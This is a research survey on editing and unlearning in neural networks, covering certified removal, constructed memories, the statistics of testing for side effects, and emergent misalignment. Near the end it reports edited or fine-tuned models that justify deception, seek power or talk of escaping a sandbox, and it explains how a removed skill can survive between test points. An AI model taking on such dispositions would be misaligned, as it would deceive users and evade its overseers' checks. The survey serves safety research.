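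Proofs that cover all token sequences are much closer to what a safety edit needs, because they leave no prompt out. They enclose every sequence in one large region, and so far they have succeeded only on sequences of about six tokens. With a larger vocabulary and longer prompts, that region would include many more mixtures that no text produces. The proof must also hold for these, so it can fail even when the edit is safe on all real text.

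Someone also has to state each preserved skill as a rule that a computer can check. The network in these experiments had only one other skill, skill B. A language model has thousands, and a proof about one of them doesn't bound the edit's effect on the rest.

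## Which architectures make the effects of an edit computable by design?

In an ordinary network, each weight contributes to many answers, so an editor has to find out afterwards which ones changed. Some other models have an exact formula for the effect of an edit, or a way to list in advance every input the edit can affect.

### Models with a formula for the edit

Kernel ridge regression predicts a number at an input x by comparing x with stored training inputs. A function called the kernel measures how similar two inputs are. Let K hold the similarities among the training inputs, k(x) their similarities to x, and y their labels. Minimising the squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on the size of the function gives

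f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

In kernel ridge regression, the prediction is linear in the training labels. If an editor changes label j by Δ and refits the model, the prediction at any x changes by exactly Δ times the jth entry of (K + λI)⁻¹k(x), where K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and those inputs, and λ is the ridge penalty.

For example, suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, and the similarity of two inputs at distance D is 2^(−D²). With λ = 0.5, the matrix K + λI has 1.5 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it, and its inverse has 0.75 on its diagonal and −0.25 off it. Raising the label at 0 by 1 therefore changes the prediction at x by 0.75 times its similarity to 0, minus 0.25 times its similarity to 1.

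| Input | Change with λ = 0.5 | Change with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.359 | 0.625 |
| 0 (edited) | 0.625 | 1 |
| 1 (other training input) | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.078 | −0.250 |
| 3 | −0.014 | −0.039 |

With λ = 0.5, the change at any input at least D away from both training inputs is at most 2^(−D²). At a distance of 3 or more, this is at most 0.2% of the change in the label. This locality bound covers infinitely many inputs and needs no testing.

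With λ = 0, the edit takes full effect and leaves the prediction at the other training input unchanged. With this kernel, this holds for any number of distinct training inputs, because its implicit feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so the spanning argument for linear layers never applies. But the model must store every training input, and the edit disturbs predictions at the points in between more.

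In a lookup table, changing one entry affects only that entry's key. A nearest-neighbour memory, which answers with the label of the closest stored record, is almost as simple. If the records sit at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, relabelling the one at 1 can affect only inputs between 0.5 and 2. Adding a record at 1.4 affects only inputs between 1.2 and 2.2. These ranges are exact, but they may not match the inputs the edit was meant to change, since an input at 1.9 gets the new answer whether or not it should.

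### Certified removal

Another line of work addresses requests to delete someone's data from a trained model. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) requires the model after removal to be nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted example. Training and removal are both random, so each produces a distribution over models. For any set of possible models, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to it may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 10% when ε = 0.1.

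Their method applies to linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights:

1. Take the trained weights w*, where the gradient of the full loss is zero. Without the deleted example, the gradient there is −g, where g is that example's own contribution.
2. Take one Newton step, w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹g, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. This lands close to the new minimum.
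3. Bound the gradient that remains at w⁻. For logistic regression with n examples of length at most 1 and penalty strength λ, it is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)).
4. Hide what remains. Even a tiny leftover gradient can point towards the deleted example, so training adds a random linear term to the loss from the start. The leftover then looks like a slightly different draw of that random term.

For least-squares regression the Newton step is exact, so ε is zero and the noise is unnecessary. In general, the worst-case leftover grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a given amount of noise is enough for only a limited number of them.

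This guarantee is measured against a retrained model, whereas locality is measured against the original. Suppose a model fits y = wx to the points (1, 1) and (2, 4) by least squares, which gives w = 1.8. Removing the second point and refitting gives w = 1. Exact removal therefore changes the prediction at every input except zero, and at x = 10 the prediction drops from 18 to 10.

Guo and colleagues point out that a model trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example, also satisfies the definition if nobody changes it at all. So a model can have a certificate of removal whether all of it changed or none of it did.

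### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network's training loss has no single minimum for a Newton step to approach. Even for simpler models, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that one Newton step is not enough in high dimensions. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers small networks, but one of its lemmas requires the training inputs to be nearly orthogonal. With 1,000 examples and 100 neurons, the lemma allows no two inputs to have an inner product above 0.0000025.

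Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid assumptions about the loss altogether. They shrink the weight vector to a length of at most C₀, then fine-tune for T steps on the data to be kept, capping each gradient at length C₁ and adding random noise to every weight. The cap limits how far apart two runs can drift if one starts from the original model and the other from a model that never saw the deleted data. The noise then blurs the difference. With step size γ, noise of variance

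σ² = 9 log(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

is enough for the guarantee, where δ is a small allowance for failure.

For δ = 0.00001, the total noise added to each weight over the run has a standard deviation of about 10/ε times (C₀ + C₁γT). At ε = 1, the noise in a single weight is about ten times the sum of the whole shrunken weight vector's length and the furthest the gradients could move it. A version with weight decay stops the noise from accumulating, but it shrinks the weights by more than half at every step. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation in practice and report better results than earlier methods, but I don't expect the method to transfer easily to a model with billions of weights.

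Repeated deletions, like repeated edits, also make it unclear which model to compare the result with. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) notes that retraining from scratch is no longer the obvious reference, because the current model results from a history of learning and unlearning.

Partitioned training comes closer to a locality bound. SISA splits the training data and trains a separate model on each part, so deleting an example means retraining only one model. If the models vote, retraining one can change the overall answer only on inputs where the winner led by two votes or fewer, and these inputs can be identified from the original votes. However, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), SISA's overhead is prohibitive for large language models.

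### Building an MLP from a table of facts

One can also write facts directly into a network's weights. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a table that assigns a value to each key, with a vector for every key and value. The MLP stores the table if, given any key's vector, its output has a larger inner product with the correct value's vector than with any other value's.

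The construction has two parts. A random matrix compresses each value into a short code, and its transpose expands the code into an output that points to the right value. A gated layer maps keys to codes by multiplying two linear functions of the input, one of which first passes through a non-linear function. The weights inside the non-linear function are chosen at random and then held fixed, so the layer's output is linear in the other weights. Solving a system of linear equations for those weights makes every key produce exactly its code.

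An edit to this network is easy to analyse. Changing one fact changes the required code at one key, and an editor can solve the equations again while keeping all the random weights fixed. Every other stored key then gives exactly the same output as before, although outputs for inputs between the keys may change.

The construction works for almost any set of keys, provided the values are distinguishable. For well-separated values, it needs a number of parameters proportional to F log V, where F is the number of facts and V the number of possible values. At a fixed precision, no design can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because there are V^F possible tables to tell apart. But in the experiments, MLPs trained by gradient descent stored the same tables with about a twentieth of the parameters.

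Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a simpler construction with a formula for all inputs. Their MLP adds up the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the input. If an edit replaces the value v at key k with v′, the output at any input z changes by exactly

(v′ − v) K(k, z).

Here K(k, z) approximates the square of the inner product of k and z. Squaring makes small overlaps much smaller. With d = 4,096 dimensions, two random keys typically overlap by 1.6%, which squares to 0.024%. But the approximation needs around d² hidden neurons, about 17 million, to be that accurate.

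They also prove a margin, meaning a minimum lead of the right value over every other. For random keys and values in d dimensions and m hidden neurons, it is at least

1 − c√(F log F / (md))

for some constant c, with high probability. The margin stays positive as long as the number of parameters grows like F log F. A table with a few changed entries has the same size, so the theorem applies to it as well, and covers the edited and unedited facts together.

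Garcia and colleagues prove that an ordinary MLP is also a kernel memory of its own outputs on a set of stored examples, provided the hidden activations for those examples span the hidden layer's space. If one of those outputs is changed and the last matrix is refit by least squares, the outputs on other inputs change in proportion to the interference coefficient. Constructed MLPs also have a known list of keys and a proven margin for each fact.

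A transformer needs that margin because attention delivers the key with some error. The extension to a full transformer block requires this error to be small compared with the margin divided by the MLP's Lipschitz constant. Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off in experiments. Adjusting the embeddings to fit more facts into an MLP raised its Lipschitz constant and made the MLP harder for a transformer to use.

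### Swapping the whole module

If all the facts sit in one module, an editor can replace the module instead of adjusting it. Dugan and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer that completed sentences about who wrote which book. They froze a fact-storing MLP in the model, trained the rest around it, and then swapped in an MLP that stored a different table of facts. The model gave the new authors with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on all other tokens rose by about 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, swapping scored twice as high as MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ROME on a combined measure of reliability, generality and locality.

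Garcia and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16,384 facts. The table gives their results, in per cent, for changing 1,638 of those facts. The last column is the rise in perplexity on tokens other than the author's name.

| Method | Edited facts | Rewordings | Other facts kept | Combined score | Perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module swap | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 2.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2 | 48.2 | 76.6 | 55.0 | 1.0 |
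| MEMIT | 0.4 | 0.3 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ROME | 83.4 | 83.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 140.5 |

Swapping does far better than AlphaEdit and MEMIT on the facts but slightly worse on everything else. The comparison also favours swapping, because the new module learns the complete revised table, while the other methods adjust the old weights. The modules in both of these tests were trained by gradient descent, so the construction theorems don't cover them. In a separate test, a constructed module scored above 98%, compared with 84.7% for the best alternative, but it raised perplexity by up to 11%.

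Other tokens are disturbed because a small router blends the fact module's output with that of a second module for general language, and its weight on the fact module is never exactly zero. If the router could switch the fact module off completely, as a hard gate does, tokens that didn't use it would stay exactly the same until the text itself changed.

The one-layer setting matters a great deal. To keep facts inside the module, both teams removed residual connections, fixed parts of attention, and gave every book and author a single token. When Garcia and colleagues relaxed the test to require only that the model answer correctly with its original module, it stored two to eight times as many facts for most types of module. They take this as a sign that attention was memorising some of the facts, which swapping the module would not change.

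### Language models with separate memories

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 382 million parameters to look up facts in a database. They filled the database with 54.6 million facts extracted from Wikipedia, inserted lookup calls into the training text, and excluded the returned values from the training loss so that training did little to make the model memorise them. When the model generates text, it produces a query such as a person's name and "birth date", and the database returns the closest match.

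Editing a fact means editing a database entry. If the model always picks the most likely token, the edit provably leaves the output unchanged on any prompt where no lookup returns the edited entry. Finding those prompts requires running the model. Deleting an entry is riskier than changing one, because approximate matching may return a similar entry instead.

The rest of the evidence is empirical. On a standard unlearning benchmark, deleting entries made the model forget the target facts without worsening its other answers. But there is no proof that the weights hold no copy of a deleted fact, since the training method only discourages memorisation.

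*STEM* (2026) describes a transformer in which each token has its own vector in certain layers. Replacing the vectors for "Spain" with those for "Germany" makes the model continue a prompt about Spain much as if it were about Germany. This edit can't affect a text that doesn't contain the token "Spain", because the model never reads the edited vectors. In texts about Spain, however, it affects every fact at once. The little collateral change the paper reports is a measurement, not a bound.

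*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves et al., 2026) similarly separates a vision model's memory of individual training images from its weights, so that deleting an image's key makes the model forget that image.

Memories that a model builds from a conversation are harder to separate. Ramesh (2026, *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*) modified the open language model Gemma 3 to record which exchange each stored key and value came from. Deleting an exchange removes its entries and recalculates the weighting of the others. On 32 test prompts, the result matched an independent recalculation almost perfectly (KL divergence below 10⁻¹⁰).

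The memory left after the deletion did not match one rebuilt from the conversation without the deleted exchange. The model had already read the deleted text when it computed the later entries, so those entries still carried traces of it. For some records, an attack could tell that the model had once stored them.

Even an exact guarantee about such a memory can expire. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026) studies a memory in which some entries have a weight of exactly zero, so removing one has no immediate effect. But if a later addition would have made the removed entry active again, the memory will then differ from one that had kept it.

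### What separate records cost

Keeping facts separate can take a very large number of parameters. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple memory in which all embeddings are at right angles to each other and each pair of a subject and an answer gets its own three neurons. With 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and ten relations, this memory needs three million neurons and about 12 billion parameters to hold 10,000 facts. Letting the embeddings overlap reduces the requirement to nearly the number of facts, but the overlap causes interference.

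The effect on capability varies. Ramesh's modification raised perplexity by 1.9% in a model with 4 billion parameters, but by 11.7% in one with 12 billion. Zhao and colleagues' lookup model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 for factual accuracy in written biographies, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0 for Llama-2 7B. The lookup models' general language skills were about the same as those of ordinary models. Nobody has shown that this holds at the scale of current leading models.

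Separate records make it easy to list what an edit can change, but they also prevent ripple effects, the updates to other facts that should follow from the edit. If a database lists the Space Needle's city and country separately, changing the city to Paris leaves the country as the United States. Adding rules that connect the facts allows these updates, but it also widens the set of answers that an edit can change.

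Much of what a model learns has no record to edit. Zhao and colleagues restrict their database to simple facts about named things and leave general knowledge and language skills in the weights. An editor can therefore delete a person's birth date from the database, but not the model's ability to write persuasive lies. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with deletion, where a fact or capability may come from training records that nobody can identify.

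## What can testing prove about side effects?

Most models have no separate record for each fact, so their editors rely mainly on tests. Suppose a tester runs the original and edited models on N out-of-scope prompts and finds no changed answers. If the true rate of change is p, the chance of finding no changes is (1 − p)^N. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N.

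According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this "rule of three" first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators require it for side effects that never occurred in a drug's trials.

With 3,000 clean prompts, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows a million altered answers in a billion queries. These numbers are realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Lowering the limit to one altered answer in a billion would take three billion clean prompts.

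### When the 3/N rule holds

The tester has to draw the prompts from the distribution that matters. The rule also works for a subgroup of prompts, but with the subgroup's own sample size. If only 50 of the 3,000 prompts are about the edited subject, where ROME tends to do most of its damage, the limit for that subject is 6%.

The draws also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 300 questions make 3,000 prompts, but if the rewordings tend to change together, the limit is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. Repeating a prompt causes the same problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collects 100 responses to each of 90 prompts. If all 9,000 responses were clean, the rule would seem to give a limit of 0.03%. But if each prompt either always fails or never fails, the repeats add no information, and the limit is 3.3%.

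*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures concentrate on particular inputs, and more so when the final answer is a majority vote over more attempts. For nine combinations of a model and a question template, 100,000 trials produced no failures. Even that result is consistent with 30,000 failures in a billion trials.

Finally, the check has to detect the changes that occur. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a report of none. An editing test that reads only the first few tokens of an answer is not thorough, because it misses changes that appear later.

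### A skill that survives between the test points

A clean sample puts an upper bound on how often behaviour changes, but an editor may want to know that it never does. Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite, deterministic black-box test can establish this for the removal of a skill. "Black-box" means that the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and "deterministic" means that the same answers always lead to the same next input and verdict.

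The proof hides the skill between test points, using three ReLU neurons that read one input, x:

tent(x) = β[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)].

This function is zero up to c − w, rises with slope β to a height of βw at c, and falls back to zero at c + w. Beyond c + w, the slopes β, −2β and β add up to zero, so the function stays at zero.

Suppose an edit has removed a skill, so that the skill's output is −1 for every x between 0 and 1, and a tester checks x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Adding a tent with c = 0.55, w = 0.02 and β = 100 raises the output at 0.55 to +1. The skill then fires everywhere between 0.54 and 0.56, but all eleven tests still return −1 because none of them checks a point in that range.

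If the model has several inputs, the tent can depend on just one of them. Any finite set of tests uses finitely many values of that input, so there is always a gap between tested values, and the tent can be narrow enough to fit in it.

Choosing each test in light of earlier answers doesn't help. After a tester has examined a network that has truly lost the skill, one can add a tent that avoids every input tried. On the altered network, a deterministic tester gets the same answers, so it makes the same choices and reaches the same verdict. If it ever approves a genuine removal, it will therefore also approve a network that still has the skill. The argument also works against a claim of locality, since one can add the tent to the output of a skill that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

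The theorem does not apply to testers who choose inputs at random, because nobody can place the tent to avoid inputs that have not been chosen yet. It also does not apply to testers who can inspect the weights. Even partial knowledge of the weights can be enough to prove a limit on the output between tested points. If the tester in the example knew that the output could never change with a slope above 10, readings of −1 at points 0.1 apart would prove that the output stays at or below −0.5 between them. For a large model, the known limits on slope are so loose that a grid fine enough to use them would need an impossible number of points.

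The number of possible text inputs is finite but far too large to try them all, and a detector neuron like those in gated edits can respond to just one prompt.

### Edits that passed their tests

Uddin and colleagues built a two-input network to demonstrate the theorem. After the edit, skill A did not fire on any of 40,401 grid points or 300 random inputs, and a solver proved that skill B was intact. The solver then found an input on which skill A still fired. The skill had survived in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid lines 0.002 apart.

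The grid had 40,401 points but only 201 distinct values of the input that mattered, so it was less thorough than its size suggests. The band covered about 0.15% of the region, which is the chance that a single random point would land in it. A sample of 300 random points would miss the band 64% of the time, but 2,000 would find it with 95% probability, which in this case makes them a better test than a grid twenty times as large.

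Such pockets can also arise without anyone building them. Uddin and colleagues trained 160 networks with four or five inputs. In three of them, an edit passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, as well as the checks on skill B, yet the solver found that skill A survived. They found no such cases among 160 networks with two or three inputs. None of two million random inputs landed in a surviving pocket, so by the 3/N rule the pockets cover less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

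They conclude that passing a test suite isn't evidence of removal. I think this is too strong, because if the behavior never appears in a random sample of inputs, that is good evidence that it survives on only a small share of them. The three cases also come from tiny networks, so they are weak evidence of how common such surviving behavior is in language models.

### Random users and deliberate attackers

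The theorem and the 3/N rule are compatible because the rule puts an upper limit on how often a side effect happens, while the theorem concerns whether it can happen at all. If a side effect occurs on a millionth of the inputs, a test of 1,000 random prompts will miss it 99.9% of the time, but a billion random queries would still trigger it about a thousand times.

That may be acceptable if the edit changed where the model places a landmark and the queries come from ordinary users. It is much less acceptable if the edit was meant to remove instructions for making a weapon. Even if a working prompt would rarely turn up in a random sample, an attacker can search for it and, after finding it once, reuse or publish it.

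Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures before any occur. For each test query, they estimate the probability of a bad output, even if the model's response was harmless. They fit a line to the ten riskiest queries, relating a transformed probability to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend it to larger deployments. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

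This method is useful for deciding where to look, but it gives a forecast, not a bound. Its predictions for the riskiest single query were too low 34% of the time. It also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but a determined attacker will choose queries that don't. And tests outside a tent can't detect it, because the output is flat right up to the tent's edge.

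### Looking for changes nobody expected

A tester also has to decide what to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate this step:

1. Group a large set of prompts by topic, and collect responses to each prompt from both the original and the changed model.
2. For each group, show a language model (GPT-5) about 20 responses from each side and ask it to describe how they differ.
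3. Give that description to a second language model, along with a response to a prompt that GPT-5 did not see. Without knowing which model wrote the response, it scores how well the text fits each one.
4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for testing many descriptions at once.

As a check, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Hindu or a narcissist, and ran the procedure on prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description. Some personas were much harder to detect. Only 10% of the prompt groups revealed opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to adopt that persona.

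The next experiments examined three real interventions: training Llama-3.1 8B on another model's reasoning, making ten ROME edits to Llama-3 8B, and training Llama-2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the statistical test, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Statements about personality and values (of 135) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (of 50) | Questions about misconceptions (of 15) |
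|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

One of the ten ROME edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the place where a theatre director had lived, and another inserted Tajikistan. The edited model then kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described film actors as exiles and political prisoners. It also turned ordinary questions into psychological questionnaires. Yet results on a standard yes-or-no test of the same personality statements had changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

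Pope and colleagues also report "ethical drift", in which the edited model is more willing to justify deception or seek power, but the evidence for this is weaker. They score each description by the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of responses, one from each model, so guessing would score 0.5. The description of actors as political figures scored 0.88 on the prompts that produced it. A description about wanting to escape a sandbox scored 0.58 on the prompts that produced it and 0.49 on others. These results all come from a single set of ten edits, so they don't show how often ROME causes such drift.

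The Harry Potter model was more likely to leave sentences unfinished or get facts wrong, including on topics unrelated to the books. The effect was mild, with no score above 0.64.

### What the procedure can miss

The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the surviving descriptions to 5%. A surviving description helps tell the models apart, but some of its details may still be wrong. The result also depends on the scoring model. For the ROME edits, an average of 29 descriptions per prompt set survived with the main scorer, but only 14 and 17 with two alternatives.

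The 5% figure doesn't measure how many side effects the procedure misses, and the procedure is poor at finding rare ones. If an edit completely transforms a fraction f of responses and leaves the rest alone, the score can be at most 0.5 + f/2, so a score of 0.62 requires at least 24% of responses to change. The paper estimates that reliably detecting a score of 0.62 among 135 descriptions takes about 400 judgements per description. If only 1% of responses changed, the same formula would give about 240,000. The procedure is therefore good at finding broad changes that nobody thought to test, but a large random sample with a specific check is better for finding rare ones.

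### Testing several edits and stopping early

The 3/N rule assumes that a tester fixes the number of prompts in advance and tests one edit. Suppose an editor tries 20 edits, each of which changes 0.1% of answers, and tests each on 3,000 prompts. Each edit has a 5% chance of showing no changed answers in its test, so there is a 64% chance that at least one edit shows none. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the 20 edits corrects for this and raises the limit from 3/N to about 6/N.

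Stopping the tests as soon as the results look good causes a similar problem. A confidence sequence solves it by giving an interval after every test, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this method to experiments that alter a network's internal activations. The method also works for edits if each test records whether the answer changed.

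The simplest version that lets the tester stop at any time gives an upper limit of 5.8% after 3,000 clean prompts, compared with 0.1% from the 3/N rule. A better version uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a proposed rate of change. If that rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The tester can therefore reject any rate against which the gambler reaches that amount. With Asiaee's betting rule, the limit after 3,000 clean prompts is about 0.2%, which is twice the 3/N limit but still lets the tester stop at any time.

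Testers can also concentrate on prompts where they suspect damage, as long as they reweight the results. Suppose 1% of real queries concern the edited subject, and the tester draws 30% of prompts from that group and the rest from ordinary traffic. Prompts about the subject then make up 30.7% of the test, so each gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03, and every other prompt gets a weight of about 1.43. The weighted average is still an unbiased estimate of the damage rate in real traffic, even if the tester changes the suspect group based on earlier results.

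Targeted sampling helps more with finding failures than with showing that they are rare. In one of Asiaee's experiments, certifying that a simplified network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time took 64 tests with ordinary sampling and 131 with targeted sampling. The certificate applied only to the kind of test declared in advance. The same simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time in tests that swapped a tenth of its internal values, and 69% in tests that swapped half.

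## What would a guarantee have to cover to be useful for safety edits?

Editing a fact has a fairly clear goal: the model should place the Space Needle in Paris and change some related answers to match. A mistake usually causes only a few wrong answers. Removing a dangerous skill is harder because no prompt should bring it out, including prompts designed to do so. A disposition, such as a willingness to deceive, can show up in a conversation about anything, so almost every input is in scope for an edit that changes it. The edit should then preserve other features of the same answers, such as their accuracy, rather than the answers to a separate set of inputs.

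### Deciding what should change

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should adjust its other beliefs after learning something new. In one example, an edit adds the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't specify which. The right adjustments also depend on the model's earlier beliefs, so the same edit could correctly change an answer in one model and not in another.

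Negations are especially open-ended. If the UK prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places. Many safety edits have this form, because they specify what the model should stop doing but not what it should do instead.

Researchers can compute the correct consequences of an edit when the training data describe an artificial world. Hase and colleagues trained transformers on sentences generated from a database of facts and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability each related statement should have after an edit, and the edited transformers' probabilities consistently differed from those values. Nobody has such a reference for a model trained on the internet.

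In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by treating every ripple effect as damage. They report that even the best existing method severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts. But a bound built on their definition would penalise an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris if the model then also placed it in France.

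*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* lists, for each edit, the related facts that should change and those that should stay the same. Averaged over five editing methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did change to the right answer, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit correctly changed more facts than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%) but also made more of the facts that should have stayed the same wrong (71.2% against 65.9%). GLAME did better than both on both measures, so the trade-off isn't strict.

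Part of the conflict is geometric. Suppose the keys of a fact that should change and a fact that should stay have a cosine similarity of d at the edited layer. To leave the second fact's value exactly as it was, the weight change must map the second key to zero. It can then act only on the part of the first key perpendicular to the second, which has √(1 − d²) of the first key's length. The smallest weight change that works is therefore 1/√(1 − d²) times as large as without the constraint. This factor is 2.3 at a similarity of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99, and a larger weight change can do more damage elsewhere.

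The paper's method plans the new values for all the listed facts together, and refuses an edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers. It refused about 4% of edits on Llama-3 8B. It scored 72.4 and 63.8 on two tests of facts that should stay unchanged, compared with 55.7 and 41.4 for AlphaEdit. However, an audit covering 600 edits found that about one list in ten had an invalid or conflicting entry. A proof that the edited model matched such a list would also guarantee that the model reproduced the list's mistakes.

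With moral judgements, even the list of rewordings is debatable. Ripa and Davies used GPT-2 XL to test edits to 1,200 judgements about specific actions. After editing with ROME, the model gave the new judgement on practically all the original prompts and on 79% of prompts with a reworded verb, but on only 27% of prompts with a reworded action. With LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, the figures for the two kinds of rewording were 93% and 86%. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral reasoning may be spread over more of the network than facts are. They also give a simpler explanation, that ROME takes its key from the action, so rewording the action changes the key.

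One of Ripa and Davies's example rewordings of cheating in an exam is "bending the rules during an exam", which many people would judge less harshly. An edited model that kept its old judgement for that wording might be right. The edits barely changed judgements of neighbouring actions, but Ripa and Davies call their prompts and their measure of locality limited, so this is weak evidence that moral edits are local.

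### A definition that a computer can check

Proving that an edit has removed a behaviour requires a rule that decides, for any output, whether the behaviour is present. Uddin and colleagues could prove removal because the skills they studied, such as comparing counts of quotation marks, had such rules. They point out that real harmful capabilities have no such rule, since people disagree about whether a given output is harmful. They think a framework for deciding this is needed before their method can be applied to real harms.

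An editor could use a trained classifier as the rule. The proof would then show that the classifier never flags the edited model's output, not that the output is never harmful. If the classifier misses harmful instructions written in an unusual notation, the proof could still hold for a model that produces them. Testing has the same weakness, but testers can read the outputs and notice that the classifier was wrong.

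The guarantee also needs to define the behaviour it preserves. "Ordinary chemistry still works" could mean that every answer is identical, that accuracy on an exam hasn't fallen, or that no correct answer has become wrong. An edit could meet the second definition without meeting the other two.

### Removing one thing and keeping another

A guarantee has to show that the same edit removes dangerous skills and preserves useful ones. Neither claim is enough alone, because an unedited model keeps every useful skill and a model that outputs nothing has lost every dangerous one. An editor can prove the two claims separately and combine them.

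*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* measures this trade-off. Its method stops a model from reciting memorised text by changing what selected neurons add to the residual stream, so that they favour the next word of the passage less. The main experiment used 634 passages that the model OLMo-7B recited when given their openings. With up to five neuron updates per passage, the model could still be made to recite 24.5% of them. With up to 20 updates, this fell to 2.1%.

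The stronger edits did more damage, because other texts use the words they suppressed. On prompts where the original model correctly predicted one of those words, five updates made 19% of the predictions wrong and 20 updates made 53% wrong. Yet five updates changed scores on the usual tests of general ability by less than 0.4 percentage points. So a guarantee that an edit preserves other behaviour has to cover inputs close to the removed behaviour, because broad tests include few of them.

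### Training that spreads too far

Developers usually change dispositions by further training, which can affect much more than the examples cover. In the best-known case, described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws, and the models began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused it, so the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them.

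Later work has reproduced the effect, though not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six tests. The largest rise was 23 percentage points, on deception. It also cites a study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested.

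The leading explanation involves characters that the model learned to imitate before the fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies directions in a model's activations that correspond to misaligned personas, including a "toxic" one that training on narrow bad examples strengthens. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features of this kind in open models, which raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, so they are less likely to be only a by-product of it.

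If this explanation is right, the topic of the training examples doesn't limit where the change appears. Changing a direction that many inputs share can affect all of them, much as a weight edit affects every key that overlaps with the edited one. These experiments used fine-tuning on large sets of examples, so they don't show that a rank-one edit of a single fact would have the same effect.

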